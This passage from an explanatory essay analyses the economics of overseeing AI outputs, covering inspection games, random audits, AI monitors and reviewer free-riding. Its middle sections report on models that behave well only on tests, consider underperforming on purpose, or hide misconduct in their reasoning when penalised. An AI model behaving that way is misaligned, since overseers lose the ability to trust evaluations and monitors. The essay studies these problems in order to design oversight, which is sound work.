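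These participants relied too little on the AI system's assessment, while those in the Google DeepMind study relied on it too much. The DeepMind participants saw written reasoning as well as a number, which may have been more persuasive. The DeepMind researchers were also especially interested in the sentences that were hardest for the fact-checker, where following it did the most harm.

Jain and colleagues found that people improved an AI fact-checker's overall accuracy when they judged only the sentences where its confidence was low. Across 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of the people who rated each sentence. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%. Giving people just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%,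 and also showing them the evidence the fact-checker had found raised it to 91.3%.

The 280 sentences made up 15% of all sentences but contained nearly half of the fact-checker's errors, about 111 out of 236. The other 125 or so errors were in sentences where it was confident, which nobody would have checked under this arrangement. An overseer who uses confidence to select cases therefore needs to inspect a random sample of the confident ones too. She also needs to consider the stakes, which were equal for every sentence in these experiments.

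The best division of work between people and AI can change quickly. Jain and colleagues found that as people became more practised, the evidence stopped helping them and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate. AI systems improve too. Agarwal and colleagues ran their experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the best models in mid-2024. In the August 2026 version of their paper, they estimate that with the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the best arrangement would still give people a substantial share of the cases, though far fewer than before. It would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving every case to the model.

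### When another AI system does the checking

An AI monitor is cheap enough to check every output. Suppose it costs one cent per output and catches 90% of errors, each of which would cost $2,000. It is worth running if at least one output in 180,000 is wrong. Monitors can also be more accurate than people, as Anthropic's monitor was in the company's test with dangerous commands.

The main worry is that a monitor may miss the same errors that the other system makes. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave two different agents the same prompt and had more confidence in the result if they agreed. How much agreement should raise confidence depends on whether the agents make different mistakes. Suppose each of two monitors misses 10 out of every 100 errors. If their misses are unrelated, only about one error in 100 gets past both. If eight of the ten come from a gap in knowledge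 that both monitors share, at least eight get past both, so the second monitor adds little.

Systems trained on similar data or built by the same developer seem likely to share such gaps. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence for this reason, though they argue this without measuring it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) provides some evidence of a related bias. The research group tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A monitor with this preference could approve a poor output because it resembles what the monitor would have written.

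People can also overestimate how much an AI system adds to what they already know. Alex Moehring told MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, that people don't account for the overlap between their own information and the system's. A reviewer who has drawn a conclusion from a news report may feel reassured when a monitor reaches the same one, even if the monitor relied on the same report.

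A monitor can be useful without knowing more than the system it checks. In 72% of the failed runs analysed in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. The study concludes that independent judges reading the neglected evidence could have caught most of the failures. That conclusion comes from an AI model's reading of past runs, so it still needs to be tested with real monitors.

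A good monitor gives people less reason to look. Suppose it approves 95% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones, like the tests in the earlier example. Only 0.55% of the outputs it approves are wrong, so a human check that costs $10 and catches 60% of errors is worth $6.60. If the errors that get past the monitor are also harder for people to spot, and reviewers catch only 20% of them, the check is worth $2.20. The reviewer is right to stop checking approved outputs if the monitor is as good as she thinks, but by stopping she also loses the evidence she would need to find out that it isn't.

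Andrey Malenko and Nadya Malenko studied a similar problem in *Proxy Advisory Firms* (2019). Proxy advisers sell shareholders recommendations on how to vote at company meetings. In the Malenkos' model, each shareholder can buy the recommendation or do their own research. If the adviser's information is poor, shareholders rely on it too much and do too little research, so the adviser makes the vote better informed only if its information is precise enough.

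Condorcet's argument shows how a group can decide worse when each member follows a better source. Suppose 101 shareholders with equal votes research a question independently and are each right 60% of the time. The majority is then right about 98% of the time. If an adviser is right 80% of the time, each shareholder votes more accurately by following the adviser, but if they all do so, the majority is right only 80% of the time. In the same way, if five reviewers approve whatever an AI monitor has approved, the six approvals reflect only one check.

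## When the system responds to being inspected

The calculations so far have treated the error rate p as fixed, like the chance of rain. The chance of meeting a police patrol is different, because the police patrol more when drivers speed, and drivers speed less when the police patrol. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, uses the name "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating an opponent who responds to you as if he were the weather, because Crusoe behaved as though he were alone on his island until he found a footprint.

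### The inspection game

In the simplest inspection game, a worker decides whether to break the rules while an inspector decides whether to look. Neither knows what the other has chosen. A worker who breaks the rules gains g if the inspector doesn't look and receives a penalty of F if she does. Complying brings him nothing either way. Looking lowers the inspector's payoff by c, but raises it by L if the worker has broken the rules. For now, we assume that looking always reveals a violation.

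If the inspector always looks, the worker complies. Looking then wastes money, so she stops. Once she stops, he breaks the rules, which gives her a reason to look again. When L is larger than c, therefore, no fixed pair of choices is stable. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which both choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing.

Let p be the probability that the worker breaks the rules. Looking saves the inspector p × L on average and costs c, so she has no preference between looking and not looking when

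p = c / L

Let q be the probability that she looks. Breaking the rules earns the worker (1 − q) × g − q × F on average, which is zero when

q = g / (g + F)

With c at $10, L at $2,000, g at $1 and F at $9, the worker breaks the rules 0.5% of the time and the inspector looks 10% of the time. If the worker broke the rules more often, the inspector would look every time, and if the inspector looked less often, the worker would always break the rules.

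When an inspection finds only a share d of violations, a worker who responds to inspection settles at a violation rate of c / (d × L). This is the inspection threshold, the rate at which looking is barely worth its cost. At a detection rate of 60%, that rate is 0.83%, and the inspector has to look about 17% of the time.

### Why harsher penalties may not help

Each side's probability depends on the other side's payoffs, not its own. With perfect detection, changing the example has these effects.

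| Change | Violations | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 10% |
| Penalty rises from $9 to $99 | 0.5% | 1% |
| Inspection cost falls from $10 to $2 | 0.1% | 10% |
| Stakes rise from $2,000 to $20,000 | 0.05% | 10% |

A harsher penalty discourages violations at first. The inspector then has less reason to look, and violations return to their old level. Tsebelis shows that rewarding people for obeying the law, whether or not anyone checks, also reduces enforcement and leaves crime unchanged. Making inspection easier does reduce violations, because if they stayed at their old level, the inspector would look every time.

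The violation rate also depends on who pays the bonuses and who keeps the fines. If the inspector had to pay a $10 bonus whenever she found that the worker had complied, looking would cost her more, and violations would double to about 1%. If she kept the fines she imposed, looking would be worth more to her, and violations would fall.

### What people do in the laboratory

People behave only partly as the theory predicts. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports experiments in which 98 participants could steal money from one another over 30 rounds, and another 98 could pay to inspect them. A thief gained 5 points from each theft, and a thief who was caught lost 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the others. An inspection cost 5 points and earned 10 if it exposed a theft.

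With those payoffs, the theory predicts that people will steal half the time at both levels of punishment, and that inspections will fall from 83% to 20% when punishment becomes harsher. Inspections fell by less than predicted, and thefts fell too. Participants inspected more and stole less than predicted when punishment was harsh, and inspected less and stole more than predicted when it was mild. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people because people don't fully work out their opponents' best responses. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, adds that people learn slowly in such games, so 30 rounds may have been too few for them to reach the equilibrium.

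Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, reports an experiment with 200 participants in which paying inspectors more for each catch reduced theft, as predicted. It also increased inspections, which in theory should have stayed the same.

*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared fines for people who broke a rule with bonuses for people who kept it. In its version of the game, theory predicts that fines reduce violations and bonuses increase them. Fines did reduce violations, but bonuses had a much weaker effect than predicted.

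These results suggest that penalties and rewards affect the people who face them more directly than the equilibrium implies. The other side also responded as predicted, so an authority that raises penalties should still expect its inspectors to inspect less often.

### Announcing a rate and keeping to it

In the example, an inspector who decides case by case loses $10 per piece of work, whether she pays $10 to inspect it or skips the inspection and loses 0.5% of $2,000. If she instead publicly commits to inspecting a random 11% of the work, the worker would lose 10 cents on average by breaking the rules. He therefore complies, and she spends only $1.10 per piece.

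She inspects hardly more often than before. She gains because the worker knows she won't inspect less when he complies. A harsher penalty now helps her, because with F at $99, inspecting just over 1% is enough. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) proves a similar result for an inspector who must spread a limited number of visits over a longer period. If the inspector commits to the same random schedule she would have followed without committing, the inspected party complies as long as the inspector has visits left.

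If an inspector has a fixed number of visits, a worker who sees that she has none left may break the rules. Suppose she has one visit for two months, and the penalty for a violation equals the gain from it. In von Stengel's model, she should use the visit in the first month with a probability of one third, which leaves the second month unprotected a third of the time. An overseer can avoid this problem by deciding at random, independently for each output, whether to inspect it, so that there is no fixed number of inspections to run out.

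Keeping the commitment is difficult because inspections look wasteful when everyone complies. Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, shows that a government could solve this problem for income tax audits by handing the audit policy to a manager and paying her by a simple formula. This works as well as a full commitment by the government itself would. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, find that in their model an inspector who can't commit does best with inspections at regular intervals, although committing to random ones would be better. For AI outputs, software could make the commitment by selecting 11% at random and holding them until someone reviews them.

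Committing isn't always best. In *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, Leshem and Tabbach (2012) consider violations that an authority can see and partly repair, such as thefts where it can recover the money. The authority can commit to investigating all thefts equally hard, or it can investigate larger ones harder. If penalties are low, investigating all thefts equally does little to deter thieves. Investigating in proportion to the amount stolen works better because a thief who takes more is more likely to lose the money.

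### Deployed models

A deployed model usually runs on fixed weights, so penalising an output doesn't change what the model does in later sessions, though a correction may affect the rest of the current one. For ordinary mistakes, p therefore doesn't depend much on whether the model is inspected, and random inspection catches errors without deterring them.

In the earlier batch of 1,000 outputs, checking everything caught 12 of the 20 errors, but checking a random 11% would catch only one or two. Occasional random inspection can't replace constant inspection when p is above the threshold, though a small sample is still useful for estimating p when it is below.

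A deployed model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an early example in which Claude 3.7 considered getting biology questions wrong on purpose, then noted that this was probably a test of its ethics and answered correctly. The paper argues that tests remain informative only if a system can't distinguish them from real work. This matters even for systems without desires or understanding, such as a diesel car that detects an emissions test.

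They illustrate the problem with a company that gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests and deploys it for 10,000 tasks if it writes no insecure code in the tests. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it tends to write insecure code. If a misaligned assistant did so 1% of the time whatever the circumstances, passing every test would reduce that chance to less than 1 in 20,000.

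Suppose a misaligned assistant behaves as if it were trying to get as much insecure code as possible into real use. If it can't tell tests from real tasks, it does best by writing insecure code in about 0.1% of tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing and writes insecure code about ten times after deployment. If it can tell them apart, it writes secure code in every test, so passing is no evidence about its intentions. More tests may not help even if it can tell them apart only sometimes. If real tasks often contain an unmistakable sign that they are real, the assistant can write secure code until it sees one.

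An overseer can avoid this weakness by choosing which real outputs to inspect after the system has produced them, because the choice then can't affect their content. Random inspection of real work therefore gives better evidence than a fixed set of tests, but when the outputs are actions such as payments, the overseer has to hold the selected ones until the check is complete.

### Models in training

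Training changes the model according to the scores its outputs receive, so inspection during training affects its later behaviour. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the inspection game to this case. In the paper, a model's "incentive" to do something means only that training makes the behaviour more likely.

Their game has a solver, which answers questions, and an auditor, a second model that decides whether to challenge each answer. At the equilibrium, the share of bad answers is

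(cost of an audit + cost of a false alarm) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

Every term in this formula concerns the auditor. Without false alarms, the formula simplifies to c / L. A larger penalty for the solver reduces the share of answers that the auditor challenges but not the share that are bad. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues also show that training may not settle at this equilibrium, because both models change gradually and keep responding to each other. The researchers therefore adjust the rewards during training.

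One test of this used two copies of a small coding model. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor could write a test to make the program fail. With adjustable rewards, wrong programs fell from 62% to 29% of attempts, counting refusals as attempts. With fixed rewards, or with the solver trained alone, the share ended at about 60% or more. On 400 tasks from another benchmark, the share was 57% for the solver trained with adjustable rewards, compared with 84% for a model trained with a simple fixed reward. The solver achieved this partly by declining more often, and it solved fewer of those tasks. Each method had only one training run.

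Random inspection can in principle replace constant inspection here. Suppose a bad answer earns 1 point when nobody checks it and loses 9 when somebody does. If the auditor checks 10% of answers, a bad answer earns nothing on average, and at 11% training begins to discourage it. A larger penalty allows a lower rate, but the model learns from fewer and more extreme scores, which makes training less steady.

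The substitution fails for errors that the auditor can't recognise. If an invented reference always passes the check, training rewards it whether the auditor inspects 10% of answers or all of them. The developer then needs a better check more than a higher inspection rate.

### Companies

The company behind a model can weigh the gain from a violation against the risk of a penalty, so the inspection game applies to it most directly. Random inspection can replace constant inspection if the penalty is large enough. But a company can't pay more than it has. If a violation would gain it $1 billion and the largest penalty it could pay is $3 billion, the chance of being caught has to be above 25% to deter it.

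Rewards can work the same way. *Clause for Concern* (Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues) studies a buyer who pays for AI-written code without seeing which model the provider uses. Suppose good code is worth $200 to the buyer, using the better model costs the provider $100, and only a $100 expert review can show whether the provider used it. If the buyer reviews everything and pays $100 for each good piece, he keeps nothing. If he reviews a random tenth, pays $1,000 for each reviewed piece that is good and pays nothing for the rest, the provider still receives $100 per piece on average and the buyer keeps $90.

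Reviewing one piece in 100 and paying $10,000 would leave him $99. He can always do a little better by inspecting less and paying more, so there is no best contract. Garbuz and colleagues show that a best contract does exist if the buyer may never pay more for reviewed work than for unreviewed work. In this example, however, that restriction removes the whole benefit of random inspection, because infrequent inspection works only when a lot depends on each one.

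Auditors also miss things. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor inspects 8 of a firm's 20 controls each year and detects 80% of the deficiencies in those it inspects. The chance of finding a given deficiency is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32%, in one audit and about 69% over three. If a firm loses its gain when caught, a single audit would deter it only if it also faced a penalty of more than twice that gain. *Data Governance* recommends better detection or better targeting rather than more auditors. In the formula, though, inspecting 10% more controls helps as much as detecting 10% more deficiencies, so this advice depends on automated checks being cheaper than auditors.

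Firms can also make themselves harder to inspect. Heyes (1994), in *Endogenous Inspectability*, describes a plant that adds "sanitised areas", which have no real function and exist for inspectors to visit. If the firm in the audit example added 20 spotless dummy controls, the chance of finding a given deficiency would fall from 32% to 16%. An AI company could similarly offer auditors many harmless systems to examine. Random inspection therefore works better when the inspector, not the company, decides which systems to include in the pool being sampled.

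### When knowing less gives an overseer an advantage

In the inspection game, the inspector would always want to know more if finding out took no resources. Economists have also described cases where a person in charge does better by knowing less, because of how someone else will respond.

In *Arm's Length Relationships* (1995), Jacques Crémer considers an employer who can find out why a worker's results were poor. Suppose careful work raises an AI supplier's chance of a good year from 60% to 90%, and a renewed contract is worth $100,000 to the supplier. If the buyer drops the supplier after any bad year, careful work is worth $30,000 to the supplier. But if the buyer investigates and learns that the supplier is highly competent, he will want to keep it despite the bad year. A supplier that expects this has less reason to take care.

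By not investigating the supplier, the buyer makes his threat credible, but he sometimes loses a good supplier through bad luck. This argument applies only to information about the supplier's competence. If an investigation could show how carefully the supplier had worked, the buyer could punish carelessness and should investigate. The buyer also has to observe the results, so the argument doesn't give overseers a reason to leave an AI system's outputs unread.

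Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes the right to decide from actual control, which depends on who has the information. A superior with too many subordinates can't study every proposal, so she overrules them less often. Her subordinates then have more reason to investigate, because their findings are more likely to affect the decision. This benefits her if they want roughly what she wants.

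In AI oversight, those subordinates could be human reviewers. If a manager repeats 80% of a reviewer's checks and decides those cases herself, only 20% of his work affects the outcome, and he may put less effort into all of it. A manager who is too busy to recheck so much may get better reviews. The argument doesn't apply to reading a deployed model's work, because a model with fixed weights doesn't lose initiative when somebody reads its output.

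Andrea Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) distinguishes observing an expert's actions from observing their consequences. Experts who want to appear able may ignore their own evidence when it points to an unusual choice, because an able expert would usually make the expected one. Observing their actions can make them conform, while observing the consequences helps to show who is able. Prat's argument supports keeping some actions private, at least until their consequences are known.

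Something similar could happen when people rate the steps a model shows during training. If raters prefer a familiar method, training will favour it even on problems where another method works better. Scoring only the final result avoids that pressure, provided raters can tell whether the result is right.

### Reading a model's reasoning without penalising it

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere argued that developers should read this reasoning for signs of misconduct but should not train models to make it look better. The main worry, which Kovařík and colleagues describe, is that a model will learn to hide the signs while keeping the undesirable behaviour. This happened when OpenAI penalised a model for showing deceptive reasoning.

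Suppose a model cheats on 2% of its tasks and its written reasoning reveals this in 80% of those cases. A developer who reads the reasoning from 1,000 tasks would find 16 cases of cheating. If she then penalises reasoning that reveals cheating, the model might cheat on 1.5% of tasks and reveal it in only 10% of those cases. In another 1,000 tasks, she would find one or two cases. Cheating would seem to have fallen by about 90%, although it had fallen by only 25%.

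This is not an argument for ignorance, because a developer who doesn't read the reasoning loses the warning and gets nothing in return, unlike Crémer's buyer, who gains by not finding something out. A developer who reads it gives up only one use of the information, which is to score the reasoning in training. She can still stop a harmful action, repair the test that the model exploited, or delay the release.

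Separating the two is harder in practice. If she reads the reasoning from several training runs and keeps the model whose reasoning shows the least misconduct, she may select one that hides its misconduct well, even though she has penalised nothing. She will also be tempted to train away whatever she finds, because that quickly removes the visible problem. A company could limit that temptation by having a team with no control over the training rewards read the reasoning, much as Mookherjee's government hands its audits to a manager.

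## Why adding reviewers can reduce checking

An organisation worried about missed errors can add a second reviewer. If each reviewer catches 70% of errors and works completely independently, the second catches 70% of those the first missed, so together they catch 91%. A third reviewer would raise the figure to 97.3%. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives these figures as a benchmark. In practice, reviewers rarely work independently, because they usually know that someone else is making the same check.

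Even a careful second check may not be worth its cost. Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong, each error caught saves $2,000 and each check costs $10. One check that catches 70% of errors saves an average of $28 per output. A second check that catches 70% of the remaining errors saves only another $8.40. One check is therefore best, but the reviewers have to agree on who will do it. Otherwise, each may leave the cost to the other because both benefit whoever does the check, which economists call free-riding.

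### When anyone could do the check

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that the larger a group is, the further it falls short of providing the best amount of a shared benefit. Suppose a check costs $10 and prevents $15 in losses that five reviewers would share equally. The group would gain $5, but the reviewer who makes the check would spend $10 to save herself $3, so nobody checks. Downs's voter doesn't study politics for the same reason. Companies that use the same AI model can likewise leave the testing to one another.

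A check can also go undone when it would be worthwhile for one reviewer acting alone. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this case in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma, in which one volunteer is enough and everyone would prefer it to be someone else. Suppose a check costs a reviewer c and is worth b to each of n reviewers, whoever makes it. A reviewer who checks gets b − c. A reviewer who skips the check gets b unless all the others skip it too. If each skips it with probability s, the two choices are equally good when

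b − c = b × (1 − sⁿ⁻¹)

This gives s = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that all n reviewers skip the check is therefore

(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If the check costs $10 and is worth $50 to each reviewer, c/b is 0.2.

| Reviewers | Chance that a given reviewer checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| Very many | Close to 0% | Close to 20% |

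The larger team doesn't save work overall. With two or more reviewers, the team makes at least 1.6 checks per output on average, where one would do, because several people sometimes check the same output. Each reviewer gains $40 on average, exactly what she would gain by working alone and always checking, because the losses from outputs that nobody checks cancel out the value of the time she saves by skipping some checks.

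Experiments support only half of this prediction. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, but that larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) describes this as the usual pattern. But in *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), where people played the game once in groups of three to about 100, willingness to volunteer did not fall steadily as the groups grew.

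One reason may be that some people like to be the one who helps. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) gave $10 to every member of a group except one. Any of the others could give up a small sum to bring the unlucky member's payment close to their own. Between 15% and 36% of participants offered at the first possible moment, although waiting would have given someone else the chance to pay. When helping cost $1, this share was 22% if donors stayed anonymous and 36% if the researchers announced the donors' names.

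A few such people can be enough. If 15% of reviewers are like this, a team of ten has an 80% chance of including at least one. But fewer people may volunteer to read an agent's log than to help an unlucky stranger, and the eager reviewer also has to be there on the day the log needs checking.

Visible differences between people can also solve the problem. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, ran a game in which a thief could take 50 units of money from each of two or five victims. Any victim could pay to get everyone's money back. When the cost was 25 units for every victim, each was less likely to pay in the larger groups. When it was 25 for one victim and 35 for the rest, the groups came to rely on the victim with the lower cost. These victims were at first less likely to pay in the larger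 groups, but over the rounds they became equally likely to pay in both group sizes.

The 252 participants couldn't discuss who should pay, so they used the difference in cost to predict who would. A review team might similarly leave a change to the person who knows that part of the code best. This works only if everyone agrees who that is and she knows the others are relying on her.

### When reviewers vote

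Some organisations check an output by having several people, say five, judge it and then following the majority. Condorcet's argument for large groups assumes that their members are as well informed as those of small ones. In *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, Mukhopadhaya (2003) shows that this assumption can fail, because a juror on a larger jury has less reason to pay attention in court. A larger jury may therefore make worse decisions.

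*Voting with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim, 2015) reports an experiment in which groups of students voted on whether a hidden jar was red or blue. Everyone in a group earned 100 points if the majority was right. Before voting, each student could pay to draw a ball, which matched the colour of the jar 70% of the time.

Drawing a ball raises a student's chance of voting correctly from 50% to 70%, but her vote matters only if the others are evenly split. A ball is therefore worth

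0.2 × (chance of a tie among the others) × 100 points

In a group of three where the other two members each draw a ball, their votes tie 42% of the time, and a ball is worth 8.4 points to the third member. If it costs 8 points, it is just worth buying. In a group of seven, a tie is less likely, and a ball is worth 3.7 points if all the others draw and 6.3 if none do. Nobody should buy one at that price, so the group should do no better than a coin flip.

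| Group size | Students who should buy a ball | Students who did | Correct decisions in theory | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 58% | 78% | 65% |
| 7 | 0% | 51% | 50% | 71% |
| 13 | 0% | 46% | 50% | 76% |

The students bought slightly less information in larger groups, but the difference could be due to chance. The larger groups decided better because they had more informed votes in total. Many students seem to have acted as though they were deciding alone, in which case a ball would have been worth 20 points. That can't be the whole explanation, since some students in groups of three still bought a ball when it cost 25 points.

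Free-riding was much stronger when a ball revealed the colour with certainty. In that case, the share of students who bought a ball fell from 82% in groups of three to 56% in groups of seven, and correct decisions fell from 99% to 95%. Both changes were close to what the theory predicted. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that the students may have understood the incentive to free-ride more clearly when they didn't have to worry about misleading information. If so, reviewers may be most tempted to leave a check to others when one person can settle the matter, for example by rerunning a calculation.

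Bag, Levine and Spencer (2005), in *A Note on: Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, show that Mukhopadhaya's result depends on his assumption that all jurors behave alike. If some jurors pay attention while others don't, accuracy stops improving beyond a certain jury size but doesn't fall. Their argument still favours small juries, especially when they consider the effort of paying attention as well as the accuracy of the verdict.

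The students couldn't settle into roles because they joined a new anonymous group in every round, but a permanent review team could. Its inattentive members would then not reduce accuracy, though anyone who counted their votes as separate checks would overestimate how much checking was done.

### When two people monitor one system

Social loafing is a related problem in which people put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. In Cymek, Jahn and Manzey's *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), 36 people ran a simulated chemical plant. One of their three tasks was to compare an automated controller's diagnoses with the raw data. Some were solely responsible for this task, while others shared it with a partner and knew that the researchers would judge only the pair's combined result.

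Out of 144 diagnoses, people working alone fully checked 112 on average, while people with a partner checked 85. Between them, two partners checked 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone. If both had worked at the solo rate and chosen cases independently, they would have covered about 137. The experiment had too few participants to rule out a modest benefit from the second person, but the drop in individual effort was clear.

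Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Scott Sagan of how such losses could build up. In his example, each added person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse. The table applies the same idea to reviewers who catch 70% of errors alone and lose 15% of that ability for each colleague.

| Reviewers | Each one catches | Team catches | Team would catch without loafing |
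|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 59.5% | 84% | 91% |
| 3 | 49% | 87% | 97% |
| 4 | 38.5% | 86% | 99% |
| 6 | 17.5% | 68% | 99.9% |

In this example, a fourth reviewer makes the team slightly worse, and a team of six catches fewer errors than one person. The real loss per colleague may be smaller, and it probably doesn't keep growing at the same rate.

A follow-up by Cymek, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), tested whether individual feedback would help. People who shared the monitoring task and expected no individual feedback made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even together, the partners did no better than one person. When partners expected to learn afterwards how each had performed, they each checked about as much as people working alone, and together they found more failures than one person did. The feedback came only after the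 experiment, so expecting it must have made the difference.

A 25% drop in the share of failures each person finds does not always cancel the benefit of a partner. If one person working alone would find 70% of failures, two independent partners who each found a quarter fewer would together find about 77%. The pair would do no better than one person only if that person would find about 89% or more alone. If a pair does no better even though one person alone would find less than that, the partners must also be missing many of the same failures.

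An earlier experiment found no benefit from a second person either. In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) had students fly a simulated aircraft alone or in pairs, with an automated aid telling them when to respond to events. According to Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, the aid failed to mention six events and gave six wrong instructions, although the other instruments were always right and the students knew it.

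The experiment had 48 one-person crews and 48 two-person crews. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six events the aid failed to mention and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions, with no clear difference between one person and two. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference. Teaching students about these two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but did not help them notice events the aid had missed.

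The experiment made it hard for the co-pilot to help, because the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve and only the pilot could press the response buttons. But many human reviewers of AI systems also have other work to do. Cymek and colleagues note that the experiment didn't measure how often each person checked the instruments, so it can't show whether loafing was the cause.

### Seeing the first reviewer's verdict

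Cymek's 2024 experiments tested people who check one after the other, as two radiologists often do with a mammogram. Participants searched grainy images for the letter E, which appeared in a tenth of them. They had to move a tool over each image to sharpen it and see it clearly, so Cymek could measure how much they searched and for how long.

In one experiment, partners who couldn't see each other's results searched as hard as people working alone, even though they knew somebody else would check the same images. A person working alone found 40% of the targets and a pair found 71%. Two independent people with the solo detection rate would have found about 64%, so sharing the job didn't make the pairs miss more targets. The pairs also raised more false alarms, about three in 320 images compared with fewer than two for a person working alone.

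In the other experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first. Cymek had scripted these marks to be perfect for three-quarters of the session and then miss every target. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors. People working alone spent 7.6 seconds, which was not significantly different from either. The gap may therefore be as much because first inspectors took extra care, knowing a colleague would see their work, as because second inspectors took less.

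Pairs still found 67% of the targets in the last quarter, compared with 36% for people working alone. But Cymek calculated the pairs' results by combining people who had not actually worked together. The second inspectors saw no marks in that quarter. If they had seen a colleague's real but incomplete marks, they might have searched less of the rest of the image.

Other experiments found larger effects. Cymek describes an earlier study in which people checked chemicals while doing two other tasks. Those who saw a very reliable partner's verdicts checked far less, while those who couldn't see the verdicts kept checking as usual. In another study, people who proofread a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but this didn't happen when the colleague was less reliable.

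Reviewers are sometimes right to check less, since a second check after a reliable colleague's can take more effort than it is worth. In that case, the organisation should not pay for a second check or claim to have made one. If the stakes justify two checks, it can keep them independent by hiding the first reviewer's verdict until the second has finished.

### Naming one reviewer at Meta

At Meta, a programmer can ask either a particular person or a whole team to review a code change. The company suspected that members of a team were waiting for one another to do the review. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised trial with 12,500 programmers. For half of them, whenever they asked only a team, software also named one person, chosen at random from the three reviewers it ranked most suitable.

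Naming a person reduced the time that changes spent in review by 11.6%. Reviewers did not spend significantly less time looking at each change, so they don't seem to have rushed. One developer worried that the named reviewers would neglect other work, but the researchers found no significant delay for changes that already had a named reviewer. Meta then adopted the system for all changes sent only to a team.

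The result fits the volunteer's dilemma, in which the surest way to get one check is to make it one person's job. It also shows that the benefit can come without extra pay or staff. However, while people started or finished sooner, the trial didn't measure how many defects they caught. It therefore doesn't show that they read more carefully, and a named reviewer can still approve an AI system's code after a glance.

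### When an AI system reviews first

People can also rely on an AI system's verdict as they would on a colleague's. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing a rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

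| Experience of radiologist | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions, so a hospital that counted on two independent readers would have lacked a reliable second opinion where it most needed one. The suggestions came from the researchers rather than a real system, and 12 errors in 40 is a high rate, so these figures don't show how often such mistakes happen in hospitals.

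Programmers who review code from AI agents also seem to become more accepting. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who reviewed such code repeatedly. Between their earliest and latest reviews, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on particular lines. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The study attributes the change to habit and a growing workload. The agents' code might also have improved. The study's evidence that the work had not become easier was that the changes stayed the same size, but size is a poor measure of quality.

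AI reviewers can also lead people to assume that no person is involved. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), one developer said that code authors who see an AI review tend to conclude "no human reviewed it". Another said that people ignored their company's review bot because its early versions made so many useless comments. If a code author ignores the bot while the human reviewer relies on it, the author gets little benefit from either.

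Some developers therefore stop review agents from posting comments on their own, or add a note that they have read the code themselves. About half said they endorsed the AI system's accurate comments, and 56% said they dismissed or flagged inaccurate ones. These responses show the author which comments a person agrees with, but not whether that person looked for problems the AI system missed.

### Two approvals without two readers

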